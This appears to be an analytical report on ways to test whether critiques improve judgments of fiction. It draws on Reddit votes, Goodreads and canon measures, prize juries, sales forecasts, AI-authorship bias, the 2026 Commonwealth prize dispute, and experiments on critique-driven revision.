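Short stories posted online collect readers' reactions fastest. On the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts, members post stories in answer to a prompt, and other members upvote the ones they like. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) uses these votes to test how well AI judges predict readers' preferences.

Raw vote counts are misleading. A story posted early has more time to collect votes, a difference of two votes may be luck, and longer stories tend to win. Fein and colleagues dealt with these problems in turn:

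1. They dropped stories with fewer than 10 upvotes, along with very short and very long ones.
2. They paired stories and dropped pairs whose vote counts differed by less than 25%.
3. They kept only pairs in which the winner had appeared later than the loser, so that extra time could not explain the win.
4. In the pairs that remained, the winner was the longer story 65% of the time. They removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often.

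This left 43,827 pairs for training, all from before 2023, and 2,480 later pairs for testing. The test stories average 550 words.

One kind of model that they trained, called a Bradley–Terry model, gives each story a score *r* and turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B)).

Two stories with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning, and a story that leads by one point has a 73% chance. Another kind of model reads both stories and names the winner. The best model of each kind picked the winner in 78% of the test pairs. The best judge without training on the votes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was right in 73%, and small open models were right in 56% to 60%. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer judges may well do better.

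The corrections mattered more than the amount of data. A small model trained on 395,000 pairs without the timing rule did not get past 65%. Another, trained on just over a million pairs with the timing rule but without the length correction, reached 70% and mostly picked the longer story. The same small model did better than either when trained on the 43,827 corrected pairs.

Fein and colleagues read 50 of the pairs to see what the models were predicting. Winners often had a twist, a punchline or clever wordplay, while losers tended to be dry or confusing, such as a science-fiction story with too many characters and a rapidly shifting point of view. Some losers had grammatical mistakes or were incoherent, but these flaws did not generally explain why they lost. A critic that is good at finding plot holes might therefore do little to improve a judge's forecasts on these pairs.

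One result in *LitBench* is relevant to critiques, although the paper did not test them. When Fein and colleagues used reasons written by GPT-4.1 to train models to give reasons before choosing, accuracy fell to 72%. Verdicts were more accurate when the reasons discussed the plot, but most other features of the reasons made little difference. A critique also gives a judge reasons before the verdict, and plausible reasons can apparently lead a judge away from what readers liked. People may handle such reasons differently, and GPT-4.1 itself was right on only 70% of the pairs.

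The researchers also tested whether what a model had learned from Reddit applied to other readers. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote stories for 40 of the prompts, and the trained model picked the best and worst of the 64 stories for each prompt. When 46 people in Britain and the United States compared the two, they chose the top-ranked story 57% of the time and the bottom-ranked story 41% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's choices matched theirs no better than chance. The trained model had learned something about preferences that other readers share. However, the test used only 40 pairs, and taking each pair from opposite ends of the model's ranking should have made the choices easy.

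A judge who matches the votes 78% of the time can predict which short piece Reddit users will enjoy more, but this does not establish that the piece is better. Fein and colleagues note that Reddit's users lean male, educated and middle-aged, and that people also upvote for social reasons. The stories are far shorter than novels.

Still, a tester could add critiques to this test with a manageable amount of reading. One pair takes about four and a half minutes to read, and detecting a rise from 56% to 60% takes 2,400 verdicts per group, so each group would need to do about 175 hours of reading. The stories would have to be new. Fein and colleagues used posts from 2023 onwards partly to keep the test stories out of the models' training data, but a critic released in 2026 may have seen those posts and the comments beneath them.

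### Popular books and canonical books

For novels, testers have many more measures to choose from, and the choice can decide the result. *Measuring Literary Quality* (Feldkamp, Bizzoni and colleagues, 2024) reports that James Joyce's *Ulysses* had about 125,000 ratings on Goodreads, averaging 3.75 stars. *The Hunger Games* had more than 8 million, averaging above 4.3. A critique that led judges to prefer *Ulysses* to *The Hunger Games* would fail if the measure were the number of ratings or the average rating, but succeed if it were a book's place in university courses.

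Feldkamp and colleagues scored more than 9,000 novels published in the United States between 1880 and 2000 on 14 such measures, including ratings, library holdings, translations, prizes, syllabi and anthologies. They then calculated the correlation between each pair of measures. When both measures are lists, the correlation shows how much the lists overlap.

The measures of reception fell into two clusters. One contains the average ratings and numbers of ratings on Goodreads and Audible, an audiobook service, and the number of libraries that hold the book. The other contains the Norton anthologies, college syllabi, the Penguin Classics series, the Nobel Prize and, somewhat surprisingly, a list of bestsellers. Novels that experts favour tend to have lower Goodreads ratings.

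Two lists compiled by Goodreads users, "Classics" and "Best Books of the 20th Century", fall into the second cluster, so Goodreads has measures in both clusters and the split is not simply between ordinary readers and experts. Someone can give *Ulysses* three stars and still put it on a list of classics, so what people are asked seems to matter as much as who they are.

The lists in the second cluster may also have influenced one another. A student might read a novel in a course, learn that it is a classic, and add it to the Goodreads list years later. The agreement between syllabus and list would then be one opinion counted twice. Feldkamp and colleagues did not analyse the novels' texts, so their correlations can't show how much of the agreement comes from the writing.

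Several of the measures are also too coarse for choosing between manuscripts. The syllabus and anthology measures record authors, not books, so every novel by a listed author counts as a success, and an editor can't use them to choose between two novels by the same author. Counting by author makes a large difference, since 77 of the novels are in Penguin's series but 335 are by authors who appear in it.

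Almost every book in the collection had also passed some earlier selection. Bizzoni, Feldkamp and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Matter of Perspective* that the compilers favoured novels that many libraries held. If the Goodreads scores follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of the novels are within 0.36 of the average of 3.77. Editors receive many manuscripts that no library would buy, and telling those from the rest is probably easier than ranking the novels in this collection.

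### The text and its reputation

Readers may admire a novel for what is on the page, or because they have heard that it is good. A Dutch project called The Riddle of Literary Quality tried to separate these reasons. In 2013 it surveyed almost 14,000 readers about 401 recent novels that had sold well or been borrowed often from libraries. Koolen, van Dalen-Oskam and colleagues (2020) reported in *Literary quality in the eye of the Dutch reader* that readers rated Julian Barnes's *The Sense of an Ending* the most literary of the novels and *Fifty Shades of Grey* the least.

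According to Feldkamp and colleagues' summary of the survey, readers agreed more about how literary a novel was than about how enjoyable it was, and the literariness ratings were easier to predict. That makes literariness the more convenient standard for testing critiques. But readers may agree on it because they have learned from a cover, a prize or a newspaper that a novel is literary, and the survey let people rate novels they had not read.

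Van Cranenburgh and Bod (2017), in *A Data-Oriented Model of Literary Language*, trained a program to predict the literariness ratings from features of the text such as sentence length, clichés, topics and grammar. These features explained about 61% of the variation in ratings between novels, and adding the genre, the author's gender and whether the book was a translation raised the figure to 76%. This doesn't prove that readers were responding to the words, because a program that recognizes a thriller by its vocabulary can predict a low rating even if readers gave it because of the label "thriller".

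In *Results of a Single Blind Literary Taste Test with Short Anonymized Novel Fragments*, Van Cranenburgh and Koolen (2020) therefore had 48 people rate short passages from the novels without knowing the author or title. Their ratings correlated moderately to strongly with those in the big survey, so readers can judge a fair part of a novel's literary standing from a short passage, without knowing which book it is. The program's predictions matched the survey more closely than the 48 readers' ratings did. The readers may have differed from the survey because they didn't know the books' reputations or because they hadn't seen the rest of each novel, and 48 people are too few to settle it.

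Researchers could use this method to test critiques. If a critique brings judges' ratings closer to a novel's public rating but no closer to the ratings of people who read the same text without the author's name, it has probably conveyed the book's reputation. An AI critic that recognizes a famous author's style could convey that reputation without naming the author.

### Readers choose their books

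Even when ratings are honest, a book's average depends on who chose to read it. For example, readers of literary fiction might rate a quiet literary novel at 4.5 and thriller readers might rate it at 2.5, while both groups rate a competent adventure story at 3.8. If nine in ten of the quiet novel's readers come from the literary group, it averages 4.3, which is higher than the adventure story. If a film version then brings in thriller readers until the groups are equal, the novel's average falls to 3.5, which is lower than the adventure story, even though the text hasn't changed. Prizes can have a similar effect by attracting readers whom the book doesn't suit.

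To predict a book's average rating, a judge has to predict both who will read it and how they will react. A critique may help with only one of these. The tester can partly address this by comparing books with similar audiences.

### Popularity feeds on itself

Readers also follow other readers. Salganik, Dodds and Watts measured this kind of influence in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), using a music website they built. More than 14,000 visitors could listen to 48 songs by little-known bands, rate them and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands. The rest entered one of eight separate "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Every world started with the same songs and no downloads, so the eight worlds were repeated runs of the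 same market.

Hits became bigger in the worlds where people could see the counts, and different songs became hits in different worlds. "Lockdown", by the band 52metro, ranked 26th among visitors who chose without seeing the counts, but came first in one world and 40th in another. Both effects grew stronger when the site listed the songs in order of popularity. Quality, as judged by the visitors who chose independently, still had some influence. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the rest.

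A published novel gets only one of these histories, so nobody can tell from its sales or ratings whether it would have done as well in the other seven. No judge could have learned from a critique which history the novel would get.

A simple model, known as Pólya's urn, shows how large a gap in readership chance alone can produce. Two equally good stories start with one reader each, and every new reader picks a story with a probability equal to its current share of the readers. Each story's long-run share is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100%, so half the time one story ends up with at least three-quarters of the readers. A rule like the one in *LitBench*, which drops pairs whose vote counts differ by less than 25%, would keep about 86% of such pairs, even though the stories in each pair are equally good. Real readers also respond to the text, so the true figure must be lower,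 but a large gap in votes is still weaker evidence of a difference in quality than it seems.

If the luck has nothing to do with the stories, it adds noise to the proxy and makes the critiques look less useful than they are. Snowballing is a bigger problem when some quality of the text starts it. For example, a striking first line may attract the first fifty readers, and that count then attracts thousands more. A critic that praises striking first lines would greatly improve judges' forecasts, even if the line added little to readers' enjoyment of the story.

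The tester can avoid both snowballing and readers' choice of books by recruiting readers, assigning them stories at random and hiding everyone else's ratings. If the readers differ as much as those on Goodreads do, each story needs about 110 of them for a reliable average. Together they would spend four hours reading a 550-word story and 660 hours reading a 90,000-word novel, so in practice the method suits only short fiction.

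### Beliefs about the author

Even people reading alone respond to what they believe about a text's author. Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg tested this in *Bot or not*, an experiment published in *Judgment and Decision Making* in August 2026. Its first part had 1,682 participants. According to Digital Trends' *Study finds readers rate AI-written stories higher*, each read one of six short stories, three written by people and three by ChatGPT. The researchers told each participant either that a person had written the story or that an AI had, and this was sometimes false.

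According to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers' tastes* (2026), readers rated the AI stories 6% higher than the human ones for quality and 8% higher for how engaging they were. Believing that a person had written the story raised ratings by a further 3%. If human stories get the same increase from being labeled as human, truthful labels would cut the AI stories' lead in quality ratings by about half.

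The effect of the label is the more secure of these findings because the researchers attached both labels to the same texts. The comparison between human and AI writing used three stories of each kind, so a different set of human stories might have won.

About 900 other people each read a human story and an AI story and guessed which was which, but they did no better than chance. People who said they knew a lot about AI guessed better than the rest, but people who said they knew a lot about literature did not. Readers can therefore easily be wrong about who wrote a story, and their suspicions can still change how they rate it.

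Other experiments had similar results. PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* describes 16 experiments with 27,491 participants, in which readers rated the same text lower when they thought AI had written it. In the first five, the researchers varied the narrator's perspective, the emotional tone and the kind of characters, and compared poems with prose, but none of these differences consistently reduced the penalty.

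AI judges have the same prejudice. *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* (2025) found that labels shifted AI models' preferences by about 26 percentage points, more than they shifted people's. The models also judged identical features of a text in opposite ways depending on the supposed author. A critic that knows or guesses that an AI wrote a story will judge it more harshly, and so will readers who have heard the same thing. Because of this shared bias, the critique will make judges' forecasts more accurate without giving them any information about the writing.

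Testers who recruit their own readers can hide the author's identity from the critic, the judges and the readers. They can't do this with published books, but they can look at what readers do as well as what they say. *AI Bias for Creative Writing* (Abel and Johnson, 2025) reports an experiment with 654 people in which an AI label lowered a story's ratings but made no difference to how long people spent reading it or how much they were willing to pay for it.

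## Prizes and sales

The book trade keeps two more records that a tester can use without recruiting readers: the winners and finalists of literary prizes, and each book's sales. The tester pairs a winner with a book that lost to it, or a strong seller with a weak one, and counts how often judges with and without critiques pick the more successful book. These records go back decades and cover whole novels, which few testers can pay a panel to read.

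A small group of judges agrees on a prizewinner after reading some of the books that publishers sent them. Sales depend on a book's price, the publisher's marketing and whether buyers had heard of the author. Public Books' *Who Cares about Literary Prizes?* (2019) calls sales an unreliable measure of readership, since many people own stacks of books they have never opened.

### How a jury reaches its verdict

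The novelist Makkai, who chaired the 2026 Pulitzer jury for fiction and has served on several other juries, describes how judging works in *Book Prizes Don't Work How You Think*. Publishers submitted nearly 600 books for the 2026 prize. A jury usually has three or five members, who split up the first round of reading, so one judge may be responsible for 200 books. Judges stop reading a book once they realize they don't love it.

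A single judge can eliminate a book in this round. If five judges divide the books at random and four of them would love a certain novel, it still has a one in five chance of going to the fifth, who may drop it before the others see it.

Some good books never reach the jury. Makkai describes a panel whose members all agreed on a frontrunner, then discovered that nobody had submitted it before the deadline. Most prizes are for the best book of the year, and each panel decides whether that means the best executed, the most innovative or the one people will still read in fifty years. Judges also bargain, accepting a colleague's favourite in return for support for their own. On one jury, a persuasive member swayed the vote for the winner, but the jury changed its mind after lunch and a few glasses of wine.

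Discussion among jurors can improve a verdict, for instance when one juror noticed something the others missed. But it also makes their verdicts dependent on each other, and an expert panel's verdicts should be independent. Juries tend to keep their votes and near misses private, so a tester can't tell a unanimous choice from a narrow one.

### Do winners last?

In *Awards, Success and Aesthetic Quality in the Arts*, the economist Ginsburgh (2003) asked whether prizes go to works that last. For films, he compared the Academy Awards of 1950 to 1980 with three lists of the best films of all time from the late 1990s. In 18 of the 31 years, the Academy passed over the film that later opinion ranked highest. For example, *Singin' in the Rain* is on all three lists but wasn't nominated for best picture. *The Greatest Show on Earth*, which won that year, is on none of them.

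For novels, Ginsburgh used the Booker Prize from 1969 to 1982 and counted the editions of each book published 11 to 20 years after the award. He assumed that buyers had forgotten the prize by then. Three of the 14 winners did better than the shortlisted titles, nine did worse, and two tied.

Each year's list had one or two winners and three to five other books. If a winner had to beat every other book on the list, choosing winners at random would also have produced about three successes. The study therefore provides no evidence that the juries could tell which finalist would last.

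Fourteen winners is a small sample, and editions are a crude measure, since a film or a university course can keep a novel in print. But winning should itself have helped a book stay in print, so the winners' poor showing is harder to dismiss. Ginsburgh concludes that winners and shortlisted titles did not differ in quality. His data do not show whether both were better than books that were not shortlisted.

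Public Books compared nominated and other novels in a sample of 439 published since 2000. The table gives the median for each group.

| | Goodreads ratings | Scholarly works mainly about the book | College syllabi |
|---|---|---|---|
| No nomination | 48,500 | 0 | 0 |
| Nominated | 56,000 | 17 | 3.5 |
| Won | 98,500 | 23 | 15 |

Nomination alone accounts for most of the difference in scholarly attention. But the sample came largely from bestseller lists and lists of favourites, so its novels without a nomination were hardly typical of unnominated novels in general. Teachers may also choose books from prize lists, in which case the prize caused some of the later success.

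Ginsburgh's clearest evidence of luck in judging comes from the Queen Elisabeth piano competition in Belgium, which draws the playing order at random. In 11 competitions between 1952 and 1991, finalists who played on the first evening, or first on any evening, were less likely to rank near the top. Since the order was unrelated to talent, part of the ranking was luck. Novels have no official reading order, but Makkai notes that it can help a book if a judge reads it late and is still captivated by it when the jury meets.

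### What a prize does to a book

It is hard to measure how much a prize raises sales, because juries may choose books that would have sold well anyway. Winners of the Goncourt, France's most prestigious literary prize, had sold an average of 74,560 copies before the award, compared with 25,533 for the other nominees. In *Experts, Information, Reviews, and Coordination*, Lagios and Méon (2021) addressed this problem with a regression discontinuity design, which used the jury's votes to compare books that barely won with books that barely lost. These books should be similar except for the prize, so if sales jump at the line between losing and winning, the prize is probably the cause.

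Lagios and Méon applied it to 220 books nominated from 2004 to 2018, including 15 winners. They estimate that winning raised later sales by nearly 350%, or about 260,000 copies. The estimate is imprecise because there were so few winners, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 130% to 770%. The prize had the largest effect on books that had sold few copies and no detectable effect on those that were already very popular, which suggests that it works partly by making people aware that a book exists. Discounts can't explain the increase, because French law fixes a new book's price for two years.

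Many of the new buyers were disappointed. On Amazon's French site, the prize raised the probability that a review was negative by about 14 percentage points. Reviews written before the award showed no such difference. The prize might have raised readers' expectations too high or attracted people whose tastes differ from the jury's.

To separate these explanations, Lagios and Méon looked at the Goncourt des Lycéens, for which about 2,000 high-school students choose from the same list of books. It also raised sales but did not worsen reviews. This favours the explanation based on taste, though a less famous prize may also raise expectations less. In *A Matter of Taste*, a later study of the Booker, they again found that readers follow the jury's advice and are less satisfied because their tastes differ from the jury's.

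*The Paradox of Publicity* (Kovács and Sharkey, 2014) found a similar pattern on Goodreads. It compared thousands of reader reviews of 64 English-language books, half of which had won a major award and half only shortlisted for one. Over the following two years, the winners' average rating fell by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale, according to the newspaper Dawn, while the shortlisted books kept their ratings.

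A quarter of a point is a large drop on Goodreads. If ratings follow a bell curve, a drop of that size would put an average book below about three-quarters of the other American novels discussed in the previous section.

Kovács and Sharkey then checked whether the audience had changed. They used each reader's past ratings of other books in the genre to predict their rating of the new one (Chicago Booth Review, 2014). Before the award, the predicted ratings of winners and shortlisted books were the same. Afterwards, the winners' predicted ratings were lower, so the award had brought in people who don't usually like that kind of book. Some readers may also turn against a book because it has become popular. Once Kovács and Sharkey allowed for both the change in audience and the rise in popularity, winning had no remaining effect on ratings.

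A tester who compares a prizewinner with a shortlisted book could get three different answers about which is better, depending on the measure. The two may have had similar ratings before the award, the winner may have sold far more copies, and the shortlisted book may now have the higher rating. The prize caused much of the difference in sales and current ratings, so neither can confirm that the jury chose well. To use ratings as a separate check, the tester would need those from before the award.

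### Forecasting sales without reading the book

Publishers would like to know a book's sales before they print it. Wang, Yucesoy and colleagues (2019), in *Success in books*, trained a program to predict the first-year sales of hardcovers published in the United States. They took background figures on genres and publishers from books published between 2008 and 2014, then trained and tested the program on 9,702 books from 2015. It had three kinds of information:

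- about the author, the sales of earlier books and the number of visits to the author's Wikipedia page
- about the book, its genre, its month of publication and the topics in the publisher's one-paragraph description
- about the publisher, how well other books from the same imprint (the brand name on the spine) had sold.

The program compares a new book with each book in its training set and predicts which of the two will sell more. Each comparison counts as a vote on where the new book belongs in the sales ranking. The program scored 0.88 for fiction on a measure of ranking accuracy where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

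The imprint was the most useful predictor, followed by the author's previous sales and visibility. Genre, topic and month helped little. The text of the book was never an input, so the study doesn't show how much of sales comes from the author and publisher and how much from the writing. It does show that a forecaster can do well without reading the book. Part of the imprint's influence may still come from the text, because successful imprints are more selective and their editors read the manuscripts.

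Some of the program's predictions were far off. It predicted sales of about 1,500 for *The Girl on the Train*, which sold 1.3 million copies. It predicted 14,000 for *The Marriage Season*, a novel by an established author, which sold about 110. Wang and colleagues quote a reader who found that book boring and conclude that its poor quality hurt sales, although one review is weak evidence.

A critic that knows who wrote and published a book could improve judges' sales forecasts in the same way, without any insight into the writing. The tester should therefore remove those details and pair books from the same imprint and genre whose authors have similar sales records. Alternatively, the tester could give every judge the program's forecast and ask whether the book will sell more or less than that. If critiques improve these answers, the improvement is more likely to come from the text. But much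 of the difference between forecast and actual sales is luck, as the music-market experiment showed, so the tester would need many books.

### The 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize

The Commonwealth Short Story Prize accepts unpublished stories from across the Commonwealth, and its jury reads them without seeing the authors' names. In 2026 it received 7,806 entries. According to The Free Press' *Did AI Write This Prizewinning Story?* (2026), successive rounds cut these to 200, then 25, then five. A team of readers read the first round, and a panel of five judges, chaired by the novelist Louise Doughty, judged the later ones.

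The magazine *Granta* published the five regional winners on 12 May. Readers soon alleged that the Caribbean winner, "The Serpent in the Grove" by the Trinidadian writer Jamir Nazir, was AI-generated. The Indian Express' *Jamir Nazir's AI-suspected story 'The Serpent in the Grove'* (2026) reports that critics pointed to its sentence construction and that Pangram, a program that detects AI text, rated it 100% AI-generated. Pangram gave the Maltese writer John Edward DeMicoli's story the same rating and flagged part of one by the Indian writer Sharon Aruparayil, who denied using AI. Nazir also denied the accusation. He said a chronic health condition makes long spells at a desk difficult, so he dictates his stories into his phone and then edits them lightly.

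The accusers' best evidence is a comparison with earlier years. ABP Live's *The Story That May Have Been Written By ChatGPT* (2026) reports that a Pangram scientist tested 75 regional winners going back to 2012, and Pangram's detector flagged none from before 2025. If the detector simply misclassified Caribbean or Indian English as machine prose, it would probably have flagged some earlier winners too. Kejera (2026), in *Write Me a Commonwealth Story*, argues that detectors are unreliable and biased against "non-standard" English. Detectors also examine only the text, without the writer's account of how the story was written.

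The Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, refused to put the stories through AI detectors, citing consent and the ownership of unpublished work. It instead interviewed all five regional winners, examined drafts, notes and time-stamped documents, and consulted the judges, according to its *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update* (2026). On 22 June it announced that it was satisfied that AI had not written the winning stories. On 30 June it named Nazir the overall winner. The panel called his story "original, poetic, and deeply moving", according to Arts Lounge NYC's *Trinidadian writer Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize* (2026). *Granta* has stopped publishing the prize's winners. Its publisher, Sigrid Rausing, said in May that people might never know whether AI had written Nazir's story.

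The prize shows that a jury preferred the winning text without knowing who wrote it. That preference can serve as a standard for testing critiques, whoever wrote the story. The dispute doesn't show that juries mistake machine writing for human writing, because nobody has established that a machine wrote any of these stories. The Foundation's review examined who wrote the stories, not how good they are, so it doesn't show that the judges picked the best one.

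The dispute makes the prize harder to use in other ways. Readers who now come to the story have probably heard the accusation, and people rate a text lower when they believe AI wrote it, so the story's later ratings are a poor check on the jury. A tester who wants to compare only human-written stories can't be sure this is one. In a similar case, the Caine Prize, which honours African writing, announced on its *Press* page in November 2026 that it had reviewed its winner after a suggestion of AI use and that the award would stand.

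### Few winners and unranked losers

Most prizes name one winner a year, so even a long-running prize gives a tester few cases. Suppose assisted judges, voting as a group, would pick the winner in 60% of all possible pairs. In a sample of 32 pairs, the number Kovács and Sharkey used, the judges' score could easily fall between 43% and 77%. Recruiting more judges wouldn't narrow that range much, because the uncertainty comes from which 32 pairs the tester happened to get.

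A prize also gives little information about how the losers rank. A shortlist of six books contains 15 possible pairs, but the result settles only the five that include the winner. Those five aren't independent, because an eccentric choice of winner makes all of them misleading. Makkai points out that every longlist of ten has an eleventh book that nearly made it. A tester who counts that book as a failure, along with the hundreds that nobody seriously considered, treats very different books alike.

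Winners and finalists are also likely to be close in quality. Suppose the winner is the better book in 55% of such pairs, which is generous if the early Booker juries were typical. A ten-percentage-point improvement in judges' real accuracy would then raise their match rate by only one point, according to the formula in the first section. Detecting that increase would take about 39,000 verdicts in each group, and each verdict requires reading two novels.

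Pairing finalists with books that fell in the first round would give a wider gap in quality and many more pairs, but prizes seldom publish the names of those books. How a prize selects its winners also matters when choosing pairs. The Commonwealth prize chooses one winner from each of five regions, so its five winners aren't necessarily the best of the 25 entries left at that stage, because the runner-up in one region may be better than the winner in another.

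### When the critic recognizes the book

The risk that a critic passes on a famous book's reputation is especially serious when prizes and sales are the standard, because they are part of that reputation. A language model asked to critique Kazuo Ishiguro's *The Remains of the Day* may have been trained on text that says the novel won the Booker Prize in 1989. It may then call the novel's restraint masterly, without mentioning the prize, when it would have called the same restraint flat in an unknown manuscript.

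This can produce a large measured assistance effect even when the critiques don't help people judge the writing. Suppose unassisted judges pick the winner in 55% of pairs. The critic recognizes the books in 40% of the pairs and favours the winner, and judges follow it 90% of the time. In the other pairs, its critiques have no effect. Assisted judges then pick the winner in 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.55 = 69% of pairs. The 14-point gain comes entirely from the critic's memory of the results, so the critic would not help an editor judge a new manuscript.

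Removing the title and the author's name won't stop the critic from recognizing a book, because a character's name or a well-known sentence can identify it. Changing the names helps a little, but if the tester rewrites the prose enough to disguise it, the novel is no longer the same. The tester can ask the critic to name each book and drop the pairs where it answers correctly. This catches the obvious cases, but a model that can't name a novel may still associate its style with praise.

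A better check is to compare how much critiques help with books published before and after the critic's training data ends. If they help only with the older books, memory is the likely reason. The critic must not have internet access during the test, or it could look up the newer books. Human critics and judges can recognize books too, so the tester should ask them which ones they have read or heard about.

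Unpublished texts avoid this problem because they have no reviews, sales figures or prizes for the critic to remember. The Commonwealth entries are a good example, because they are unpublished and the jury reads them anonymously. Many of the finalists are also early in their careers, as the Commonwealth Foundation's *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize* (2026) notes, so a critic is unlikely to recognize their style. The tester would only have to collect the critiques and verdicts before the jury announced its choices.

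With the organizers' help, such a test could also use far more than one winner a year. The tester could pair each of the 200 stories that survived the first cut with a different rejected story from the same region. That would narrow the margin of error from 17 points to about 7. If the stories averaged 3,000 words, a judge could read a pair in 24 minutes, and judging every pair once would take 80 hours.

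The entrants would have to agree, since the Foundation's objection to AI detectors applies equally to AI critics. Running the model on the organizers' own computers would keep the stories from an outside company, but the organizers would still need the entrants' consent. The standard would also be less expert than the prize's reputation suggests, because a team of readers, not the five judges, made the first pass through the entries.

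## Whether revisions prompted by critiques improve the text

A tester can also have someone revise a story in response to a critique, then ask readers whether it got better. The standards described so far rank existing stories, whereas this test compares two versions of one story. That is easier for readers than comparing a thriller with a family saga, and nobody has to say how good either version is.

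The test has four steps:

1. A writer, human or AI, produces a draft.
2. A critic writes a critique of the draft.
3. A reviser, often the original writer, rewrites the draft with the critique in hand.
4. Readers compare the draft with the revision, in random order and without knowing which is which.

The StoryFeedback annotators said whether following a piece of advice would improve a story, but that was a prediction, because nobody made the revisions.

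### Critique utility

Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, define critique utility as the probability that a judge prefers a revision made with the critique to the original draft. They estimate it from several revisions:

critique utility ≈ (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₘ) / *M*,

where *M* is the number of revisions and each *s* is 1 if the judge prefers the revision, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if the judge prefers the draft. If a writer revises a story five times from the same critique, and the judge prefers three of the revisions, ties one and rejects one, the critique's utility is 3.5 / 5 = 0.70. The measure counts how often revisions win, not by how much.

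Yu and colleagues used this number to train critics. For each critique, the model that wrote the draft made five revisions. A larger model compared each revision with the draft twice, swapping the order, because AI judges can favour whichever text comes first. The tasks were dialogue, summaries, general questions, mathematics and code, so the results don't show how well the method works on fiction.

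A utility above 50% means that revisions beat the drafts more often than not, but it doesn't show that the critiques helped, because the writing models can also improve their drafts without a separate critic. In the final test, with GPT-4 as the judge, revisions made without a separate critic scored 72.6%. One small critic scored 70.8% before training, slightly worse than no critic, and 81.1% after. Another critic started at 63.6%, well below what the writing models achieved alone.

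### Separating the critique from the second attempt

A reviser can improve a draft just by going over it again, so testers need two control groups to measure what the critique added. One group gets only a request to revise, and the other gets a critique of a different story, with the usual length, tone and kind of advice. Some advice, such as cutting the first page, may help almost any story, and the second group shows how much of the gain comes from such advice.

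Suppose revisions beat the draft in 70% of comparisons after the real critique, 64% after a critique of another story, and 62% after a bare request to revise. The utility is then 0.70, or 20 points above an even split. Of those points, 12 come from revising again, 2 from having any critique at all, and only 6 from the critique's content.

That 6-point difference is also much harder to detect. About 50 comparisons are enough to show that a 70% win rate differs from an even split, but telling 70% from 64% takes about 950 in each group. It is more direct to ask readers to compare the revision made after the real critique with one made after the bare request, instead of comparing each with the draft.

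A language model can revise the same draft under every condition, because the tester can start it afresh each time. A human writer can't forget a critique after reading it, so a tester who uses human revisers has to assign each draft or writer to one condition at random, and needs more drafts and writers.

Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) ran these controls in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, using WritingBench, a collection of writing tasks that includes stories and poems but also technical reports. A small model, Qwen3-8B, wrote and revised the drafts, and WritingBench's automatic evaluator scored the results. The unrevised drafts averaged 72.33.

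| What the reviser received | Score of the revision | Gain over the draft |
|---|---|---|
| No critique | 73.30 | 0.97 |
| The same general advice for every text | 73.34 | 1.01 |
| A trained critic's critique of another text | 72.88 | 0.55 |
| The trained critic's critique of this text | 75.11 | 2.78 |
| A much larger, untrained critic's critique of this text | 73.82 | 1.49 |

The trained critic's comments clearly contained something specific to the text, though the reviser would have achieved about a third of the gain without them. Comments from the larger critic, gpt-oss-120B, added only about half a point to what the reviser achieved alone.

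Critiques of other texts did worse than no critique, perhaps because the reviser tried to follow advice that didn't fit. The real critique did 2.23 points better than a critique of another text, but 1.81 points better than no critique. The smaller figure is the relevant one for someone deciding whether to ask for a critique at all.

### Better critics and better revisers

Kim and colleagues also tested whether a better critic leads to a better revision. On 1,000 WritingBench tasks, they replaced a small critic with a larger one, keeping the draft and the reviser the same. Then they replaced the reviser with a larger model, keeping the draft and the critique the same. AI judges scored the critique on its own and how fully the revision followed it, and the WritingBench evaluator scored how much the text improved. The table shows the range of score changes on a ten-point scale.

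| Change | Quality of the critique alone | How fully the reviser followed it | Improvement in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger critic (5 comparisons) | +0.10 to +0.33 | −0.22 to +0.04 | +0.02 to +0.15 |
| Larger reviser (4 comparisons) | unchanged | +1.00 to +1.76 | +0.31 to +0.56 |

Larger critics wrote critiques that scored higher in every comparison, but with the same reviser, those critiques improved the revisions only a little more. Every switch to a larger reviser brought more than twice as much improvement as the most successful switch to a larger critic.

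One task was to revise a martial-arts story so that calligraphy shaped its characters, conflict and themes. The smaller critic's suggestions were a few local changes, such as adding a former rival and giving the mentor a bigger part, and the reviser made most of them. The larger critic's suggestions amounted to a coordinated redesign of the symbolism, the rival's story, the climax and the ending. The larger critic's critique scored higher (9.00 against 8.33), but the reviser adopted only isolated pieces of it and scored 3.50 for following it, compared with 8.75 for following the smaller critic's. Kim and colleagues picked this case to illustrate the problem, and they warn against concluding that smaller critics are generally better.

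The table can't show how much the critiques helped larger revisers, because this part of the study had no group that revised without them. Larger revisers would probably have improved the draft more than smaller ones even without a critique. But they followed the critiques more fully, so they probably did benefit from them.

A critique's utility depends on who revises the text. An experienced novelist might know what to do with the remark that a chapter feels airless, while a beginner might need to hear which scene to cut. A tester who reports a critique's utility should also report who made the revisions.

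### Scoring the critique, its uptake and the improvement together

If a critic's reward depends only on the final text, the critic gets credit for improvements it didn't prompt. For example, the critic might suggest a stronger villain, and the reviser might ignore this and fix the dialogue instead. But a critic rewarded only for the critique itself can succeed with advice that no reviser can carry out.

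Kim and colleagues therefore devised a joint score, TAIScore (Targeted Actionable Improvement Score). An AI judge reads the task, the draft, the critique and the revision together and gives four partial scores:

- whether the critique identifies a real and important weakness
- whether the reviser followed it
- whether the part of the text it criticized got better
- whether the critique and the revision stayed true to the original task.

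The judge then gives an overall score from 1 to 10, which is the critic's reward. In training, the critic writes four critiques of the same draft, and the same model revises the draft once for each critique. The critic then becomes more likely to write critiques like those that scored above the average of the four. Since the draft and the reviser don't change, differences in the score come mainly from the critiques.

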